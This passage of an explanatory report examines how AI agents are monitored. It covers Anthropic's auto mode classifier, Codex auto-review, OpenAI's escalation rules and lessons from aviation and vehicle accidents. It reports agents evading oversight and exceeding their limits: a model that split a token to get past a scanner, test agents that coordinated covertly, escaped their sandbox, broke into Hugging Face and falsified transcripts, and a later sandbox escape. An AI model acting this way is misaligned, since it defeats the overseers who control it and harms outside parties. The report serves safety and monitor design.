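| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would stop about 850, and the second would release all but 40 of those. But the second stage also released about 11% of the real oversteps that the first had caught. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on about 9 of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

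In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misinterpreted the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the software ends the session instead.

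Under this arrangement, a false alarm causes little disruption. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 checked actions would include about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones, so ending the session at every block would mostly interrupt harmless work. Long sessions could still reach the limit, since at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would collect 20 refusals in about 5,000 checked actions.

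An agent can also delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the subagent, so a classifier that watched only the subagent would treat the whole task as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the subagent returns its results, in case hidden instructions in a document have diverted the subagent. The classifier passes suspicious results to the first agent with a warning attached. A separate probe scans files and web pages for hidden instructions and also only attaches a warning. Both warnings go to the agent being monitored, so they help only if that agent heeds them.

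### Comparing auto mode with human approval

Anthropic considers 17% a clear improvement for people who had switched off all approvals, but possibly worse for people who read every request carefully. By August 2026 it had concluded that few users read requests that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

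The company also paid 1,053 testers to work in Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Only 6 of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to catch than the cases behind most of its real misses, where consent is unclear. Even so, the gap is large enough that the usual alternative, a busy person clicking "approve", looks like weak protection.

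Evidence from outside testers is mixed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This agrees with Wu and Gong's finding that a checker needs information beyond the action itself. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks counted in the 7% figure, but the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Apollo had withheld.

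Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, ran 720 attempts to divert each agent with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with approvals switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with less favourable results. Its 128 scenarios varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones.

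The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows actions of those kinds without a check. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions that did reach it, or 70%. Researchers wrote these scenarios to test the limits of authority, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but they show that a classifier's error rate can be much lower than that of the whole system, which also includes the rule that decides what the classifier examines.

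### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Codex must request approval to act outside those limits. With auto-review, a second agent answers the request instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

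Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but users approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is little evidence of good judgement. On artificial test cases, auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data after a prompt injection. The second rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious.

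These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83% recall on real oversteps, because the cases differ. Anthropic's classifier did better on artificial leaks than on real oversteps, and auto-review might too.

The companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's March monitor, in the third row of the table, examines sessions but doesn't approve individual actions.

| | User's messages | Agent's visible text | Tool calls | Tool results | Chain of thought |
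|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Auto-review | Yes | Yes | Relevant ones | Relevant ones | No |
| OpenAI's March monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't lead the classifier to approve something, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. It reports that including both made the classifier worse at catching oversteps. The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up. Auto-review can check this, but it reads material that could mislead it.

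Auto mode and auto-review leave out the chain of thought, so they don't depend on an agent's reasoning being honest. That independence is becoming more valuable because the Astra version of GPT-6.2 evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex stops its current work if the reviewing agent refuses three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50. The second limit catches an agent that mixes forbidden requests with harmless ones, since any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals. If the reviewing agent takes too long, Codex is told that the review timed out and that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

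A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewing agent receives the approval as additional information and can refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users overrule it. The user has less authority than the person at the reactor's manual trip switch, whose command went straight to the breakers.

Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review can't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a scheming model. They say such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review also works only when someone has switched it on, and OpenAI says the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026 were running without it.

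### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Checks on single actions work poorly against an agent that spreads a forbidden step over several permitted ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case from internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. A scanner blocked one of the model's commands because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two pieces and joined them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. The model wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner.

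OpenAI paused the model's use and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or the company. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and may let the agent continue. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user becomes a gate at that point. Because the pause takes effect before anyone reviews the alert, a slow response delays the work but gives the agent no further chance to act.

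Users who receive an alert know what they asked for, which helps them recognise a false alarm, but they also want the task finished and may not know what the agent could damage elsewhere in the company. The March monitor's serious alerts go to reviewers for a second opinion. A company could use both routes, letting users lift minor pauses and leaving serious ones to a safety team.

OpenAI tested the monitor and the model's other new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI published no rates, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out before running. The low-severity rating reflects what happened in that run, and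 the same command could have done damage on a machine that responded faster.

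## Why did early alerts not stop OpenAI's agents in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, and a security tool had raised an alert two weeks earlier. OpenAI published a technical report in August with enough dates to trace each warning to where it stopped.

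The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran them with many of its usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all of them could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

| Date | What OpenAI had | What followed | Main failure |
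|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team's observation of agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Leaders of the July response did not know what it meant | Delivery |
| 27 June | A security alert, traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Decision |
| 5 July | An alert after the package server crashed | Staff repaired the server and restarted the tests | Interpretation |
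| 8–13 July | No alert, in OpenAI's account | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Detection |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping runs 5 hours 34 minutes later | Slow interpretation and decision |

### Late May: an observation that did not travel

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the package server, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

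The team had therefore detected the two behaviours that later made the break-in possible. But the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI does not say whom the team told, or whether any rule required the team to tell anyone.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the agents' growing tendency to probe their surroundings and contact each other during training was "not that hidden". That is a fair description of the agents' messages to each other, which people saw at the time, but it is less certain for the trend, because OpenAI measured it afterwards, when its investigators knew what to search for.

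### 27 June: the alert that reached the right people

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network. A port sweep is a search for computers and services that accept connections, and it often precedes a break-in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

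The process had worked up to that point. The reading was correct, it reached people on duty, and they found its source. OpenAI does not explain the advice that followed, but the alert may have seemed normal once they knew the source, because hacking is expected during a hacking test, unlike a port sweep from the payroll department.

However, the test only required agents to attack assigned targets, and the responders knew that the agents were also contacting one another and moving through OpenAI's network. The advice was therefore poor even on the information available that day. A fuller assessment would require data on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published.

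The responders also lacked important facts. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the evening before, but OpenAI describes its staff finding evidence of this only in July. If the May observation had been attached to the alert, the responders would also have known that agents had already reached the internet.

### 5 July: repairing the server and restarting the tests

The package server failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. An alert the next day brought in responders, who found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the server. By then the agents had already held administrator access for about nine days.

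The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator access. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running within hours and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The response quickly repaired the compromised server, which was only part of the problem. Its leaders did not know about the message board, although the 27 June responders had identified it eight days earlier. Two groups at OpenAI had now seen the agents communicating, but neither group's finding had reached the people deciding whether to restart.

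Rebuilding the server also erased the messages, which were the most visible evidence, but it did not change the agents. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board existed. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board on the repaired server. If leaders had understood the agents' earlier communication, they would have had a reason to examine the model before restarting it.

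### 8 to 19 July: no alert, then a slow response

OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought. They covered many training runs and, as the company had reported in March, most of its employees' coding agents. OpenAI says they did not run on these evaluations, in which agents practised hacking with reduced safeguards, so the evaluations had less monitoring than ordinary programming work.

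On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. A block like this is also a reading, because it records that an agent tried to leave its sandbox, but OpenAI's account mentions no alert triggered by it.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, so reviewers can't assume that every line of such a record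 is accurate.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI yet had the information to recognise the announcement as a warning about OpenAI's own agents.

Staff may also have had too much to watch. In a July Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company often runs several evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

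The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's network, and nothing then connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI reports that in the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials, but their exposure was a potential common-cause failure, because an intruder who could interfere with the sensors might have hidden everything that followed.

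On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The two failures need different remedies. Better monitoring could have helped between 8 and 13 July, but on 27 June OpenAI already had a correct alert and a correct account of its source.

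### OpenAI's revised escalation rules

OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and its rules for responding. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement also covers all other use with tools. If followed, these rules would close the gap that left ExploitGym unmonitored.

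The rules include a 30-minute target for raising an alert. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Teams that can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false are expected to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas the run of 27 June continued because nobody made a sufficient case for stopping it. Staff still make the decision, but the fail-safe default is to pause the run when they are uncertain.

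Whether the rule would have covered the June alert depends largely on what counts as a false positive. The alert was accurate, because agents were sweeping the network, but someone who considers hacking normal in a hacking test could still dismiss it as false. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, and a port sweep might not have qualified.

OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a response for each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. The second example would have covered the message board in both May and June, even before anyone had shown that it was dangerous.

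The company also promised to specify who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outside organisations and approve a restart. This matters because the on-call staff in June gave advice, and OpenAI's account does not identify who had the authority to decide. The rules will also name the teams that must take part in a response. In July, that could have brought in people who study model behaviour before the tests restarted, while the company was handling the matter as a security incident.

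In August, OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short time. Automatic termination would help if the on-call engineer were asleep, but it would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff answered the alert and made the wrong decision.

### Would the current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check this, because its investigation did not cover the claims in OpenAI's report.

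Alerts could plausibly have come early, because agents set up their new message board about 60 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. Many agents also described what they were doing in plain words. METR quotes one agent's reasoning on finding the board: "We've found other agents!" A monitor that reads chains of thought would need little special preparation to notice that.

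Hindsight may still have improved the result. While reviewing old runs, OpenAI used findings from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If so, it tested the monitor on the same events that had helped to shape it, which tends to overstate how well a monitor will catch something new. OpenAI's replay test of its monitor for long-running agents had the same limitation.

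A more convincing test would use a version of the monitor from before the investigation, or incidents its developers had never seen. It would also count false alarms. METR says the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly paged staff about 1 in 200 of them, the security team would have received about 100 false pages in a few days, each with a 30-minute limit. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the important page would have stood out.

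The result may not carry over to models whose chains of thought are less honest. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their chains of thought, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The July agents were unusually open in their reasoning, so they were easier to monitor this way.

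Even if the claim is correct, it concerns only detection and delivery. An extra day's warning would have helped only if someone had used it to stop the run, and on 27 June OpenAI had two weeks' warning. The claim would be stronger if OpenAI could also show that the people paged would have acted.

### 20 September: a fast alert and a late stop

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. OpenAI had intended it to use only a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more, four of which asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

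The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This is better evidence that the monitor works than the replay of July's events, because OpenAI did not know about the incident when it built the system. But it is only one case, and it gives no information about incidents the monitor missed.

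The system should then have shut the run down automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. An agent's escape to the live internet surely should be severe enough for the 30-minute rule, and if this alert was, staff stopped the run about two hours late. The delay was still less than half as long as the one on 19 July.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that people were confused about whether the run should have been stopped at all, because it had not stopped automatically as expected. A reviewer who sees that a run is still going may assume the alert was too minor to trigger a shutdown, when the software has failed. To prevent this, the alert could show whether a shutdown was ordered and whether the run had ended, and staff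 could have instructions to stop the run themselves if it had not.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But the safety case, as OpenAI summarised it, did not cover how quickly anyone would stop the run after detection, and that step failed.

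The company also says that its training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. However, a penalty only affects how the model develops and can't end a run in progress.

OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it responded more broadly than it had in early July, when it repaired one server and restarted the tests two days later. This time it abandoned the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access.

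### Changes since October

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, with internet access barred. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents left sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they used. The company also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

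After these exercises, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open the possibility of a route that takes more effort. Escape attempts also mainly test prevention and detection. To test the step that failed on 20 September, OpenAI would have to let an alert lead to a shutdown and confirm that the agent had stopped.

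On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also described several weaknesses in the monitoring that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

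## How can a reading change its meaning between components?

OpenAI's staff had accurate alerts on 27 June and 5 July and drew the wrong conclusions from them. A reading can also go wrong in the hand-over, when the receiving component interprets it differently from the component that sent it. The valve light at Three Mile Island caused an error of this kind because it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. Accident investigators have traced four other such errors, in a rocket, two airliners and a self-driving car. A fifth can affect any monitor that reports a score.

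### A status message used as flight data: Ariane 5, 1996

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the start of main engine ignition. It carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One sent data to the main computer while the other was on standby. Both ran the same software.

That software included a function for aligning the sensors before lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not require a realignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its designers kept it. One value in the function grew with horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 gained five times as fast as Ariane 4. The conversion failed when the software tried to store this value as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

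The specification required a unit to report any such error, save a record of it and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

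Marking the message as diagnostic would have taken a bit or two and could have kept the computer from steering by the pattern. It would probably not have saved the rocket, because neither unit was still supplying guidance data. The shutdown rule was designed for a random hardware fault in one unit, which the other could cover, but here both units failed from the same cause. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

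Years earlier, the project partners had agreed to leave more useful information, Ariane 5's trajectory, out of the unit's specification. The designers had found seven variables that could cause a conversion error. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%. They believed that these three either had physical limits or a large safety margin, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. Adding the trajectory to the specification would have taken little work, although using it properly would also have required a ground test with simulated flight signals. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

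### Altitude under the wrong label: Qantas flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they hit the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dive to one of three units that send air data to the flight control computers.

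Each unit sends 32-bit messages. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, up to 19 carry its value, two show whether the value is valid, and the others identify the source and help detect transmission errors. The faulty unit probably labeled altitude values as angle of attack. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude message stands for 45 degrees in an angle-of-attack message, and the bit for 4,096 feet stands for 5.625 degrees. An altitude of 37,000 feet uses both bits, so under the wrong label it reads as 50.625 degrees. The flight recorder captured this false value when the true angle was about 2.3 degrees.

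The unit's own checks did not catch the error. The unit ran its range check before the mix-up, and 50.6 degrees would have passed anyway. It added the bit for detecting transmission errors after the mix-up, so that bit was correct for the corrupted message. The validity bits indicated normal operation.

The flight control computers had a filter for false values. They normally used the average of the first two units' angles. If either differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computers held the last good result for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the current average for one sample without comparing the units again or limiting how far the result could jump. A separate check rejected a unit for the rest of the flight, but only if its value stayed wrong for more than one second.

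| Time from first false value | First unit | Second unit | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Later, before 1 second | Back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° again | 2.3° | (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 = about 26° |

At 26 degrees the wings would have lost much of their lift, so two automatic protections moved the elevators by a total of 10 degrees to push the nose down. The captain's control stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

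For most other quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which here would have given about 2.3 degrees throughout. The designers treated angle of attack differently because two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft. A sideways airflow could make both wrong in the same direction, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the left sensor was correct.

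By the time of the dive, the faulty unit had been sending false values for two minutes. A record of these earlier errors would have shown that the unit was unreliable, but the filter reset after each hold. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle of attack repeatedly jumps. This takes little computing power, but a stricter check may reject a healthy unit and leave the aircraft with only two.

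Before assembling the message, the unit could also have attached a check code calculated from the label and value together, so that a value under the wrong label would have failed the check. ATSB recommends checking each key stage of processing, but warns that testing every step would add complexity and could make the unit slower or less reliable. The fault also had only three known occurrences in 128 million hours of operation.

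At an AI company, a monitor that scores many agents at once could attach one session's score to another session's ID number. A score of 86 would look normal, and the reviewer would stop the wrong agent. Including a fingerprint of the scored transcript, a short code calculated from its text, would let the receiving software detect the mismatch but would require some extra processing.

### An invalid reading that stopped an alarm: Air France 447, 2009

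On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls mostly pulled the nose up. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how the aircraft then stalled, meaning its angle of attack became so steep that the wings lost much of their lift. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

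On flight AF 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, according to FlightGlobal. The warning depends on the angle of attack. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* explains that the aircraft's systems ignore this angle when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. This makes sense on the ground, where there is too little airflow to position the sensor's vane. FlightGlobal reports that in the air, the angle had reached 41.5 degrees before the airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped during an extreme stall.

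The alarm could only be on or off, but there were three possible situations (stalled, not stalled and unknown). The designers had set it to stay off for both "not stalled" and "unknown". When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the airspeed reading became valid again and the alarm sounded again.

Air France and the pilots' union SNPL argued that this behaviour would have confused the crew. A source at Airbus replied that the stall was obvious after 54 seconds of warnings. The source had a good point about the crew's first mistakes, since the warning was working when they made them. But the captain returned from his rest just as the alarm stopped, so he had to diagnose the stall without its clearest sign.

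A separate message such as "stall warning unavailable" would have kept the missing reading from being mistaken for a safe one, but it would also have given a busy crew another message to handle. Sounding the alarm whenever the angle reading is invalid would be worse. On Qantas 72, false stall and overspeed warnings continued for the rest of the flight, and the crew could not silence them.

European certification rules instead require a stall warning that has started to continue until the angle of attack falls to roughly where the warning began, according to Owain Glyndwr (2012), who quotes them on a pilots' forum. Like the reactor's completion rule, this prevents an alarm from ending merely because its input has disappeared. However, if the sensor fails while the alarm is sounding, the alarm could continue after the aircraft has recovered.

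A line of code can cause the same fault in an AI monitor. Many programming languages represent a missing number by a special value, and any test of whether that value is above or below 80 returns "false". The rule "alert if the score is at least 80" therefore does nothing when the score is missing. The rule "continue only if the score is below 80" uses the same threshold but has a fail-safe default, because a missing score stops the agent.

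### History lost with a label: the Uber test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its label for her and never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
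|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

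Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions showed the object steadily crossing the road, whatever its label. Without them, the software usually treated a newly labelled object as stationary. Once it had recorded a few positions for an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle, it expected the object to follow the lane.

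The software recognised that a collision was likely 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking suddenly for these could cause accidents. With 0.2 seconds left, the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert for the operator.

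The lost history did more harm than the delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour about 22 metres from Herzberg, and would have needed about 26 metres to stop even with immediate hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. Braking then could have slowed the car, but probably not prevented the collision. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 110 metres away and needed only about 28 metres to stop, so a correct prediction even two seconds later would have left ample room.

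The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Storing a few seconds of positions takes little memory, but it is harder to decide whether two detections are the same object. Joining the histories of a cyclist and a passing car, for example, would produce a false path.

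An AI monitor could lose history in the same way if it restarted its suspicion score whenever an agent began a new session or passed work to another agent. Carrying the score over would help, but a false alarm early in a task would count against the agent in everything it did later.

### The same behaviour, a different score

The coding agent's monitor raises an alert at a score of 80. Suppose the company updates the monitor, and the new version scores most suspicious behaviour a little lower. The scores below are invented.

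| What the agent does | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the project's tests | 12 | 10 |
| Changes settings outside the project | 63 | 55 |
| Opens the database passwords without a reason | 84 | 72 |
| Copies the customer database | 95 | 88 |

Opening the passwords raised an alert under the old monitor, but now it scores 72 and raises none. The alert rule still receives a number between 0 and 100, so no software reports an error.

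The company's usual tests may not reveal the change either. Developers often report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is identical in the two columns. The new monitor distinguishes the sessions as well as the old one, and lowering the threshold to 70 would restore the missing alert.

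One possible remedy is calibration, adjusting scores to match observed frequencies. With a calibrated monitor, about 80% of the sessions that score 80 are harmful. But this holds only if the mix of sessions is similar to the one used for calibration. If half the sessions in the calibration set were harmful, the odds of harm were even before scoring, and a score of 80 raised them to 4 to 1. The monitor's evidence therefore multiplied the odds by 4. If only 1 session in 100 is harmful in normal use, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

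Experiments have found similar shifts in real safety classifiers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models that classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe, using 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was poor on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. A company could therefore make its monitor's scores less reliable by replacing the agent, without changing the monitor.

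Changes in writing style can have a large effect too. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues changed the style of replies in a dataset and gave them to language models that judge safety. The share of harmful replies that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. That is the worst case they report, not the typical effect of a style change.

Activation probes, which read a model's internal activity as OpenAI's activation classifiers do, have a related weakness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs worked less well on inputs much longer than those used in training, and developed new designs to handle them. Probes are also tied to a particular model, because a new version may represent the same idea with a different pattern of activity.

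These three studies mainly changed the monitor's input, so they are weaker evidence about the case in the table, where the company replaces the monitor and keeps the threshold. The arithmetic of that case, however, doesn't depend on an experiment.

Setting the threshold by its false-positive rate is safer than keeping a fixed score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. After an update, a company can find the new score that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

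For this it needs a stored set of harmless and harmful sessions, and has to run every new monitor on them before release. It should also send the monitor's version with each score, so that the alert rule can refuse scores from a version it has no threshold for. The version number barely increases the size of a message. Labelling the stored sessions takes people's time, however, and the set becomes outdated as agents take on new work. Refusing unknown versions will also freeze agents unnecessarily whenever someone updates the monitor but forgets to update the alert rule.

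### When no alert means that nobody was looking

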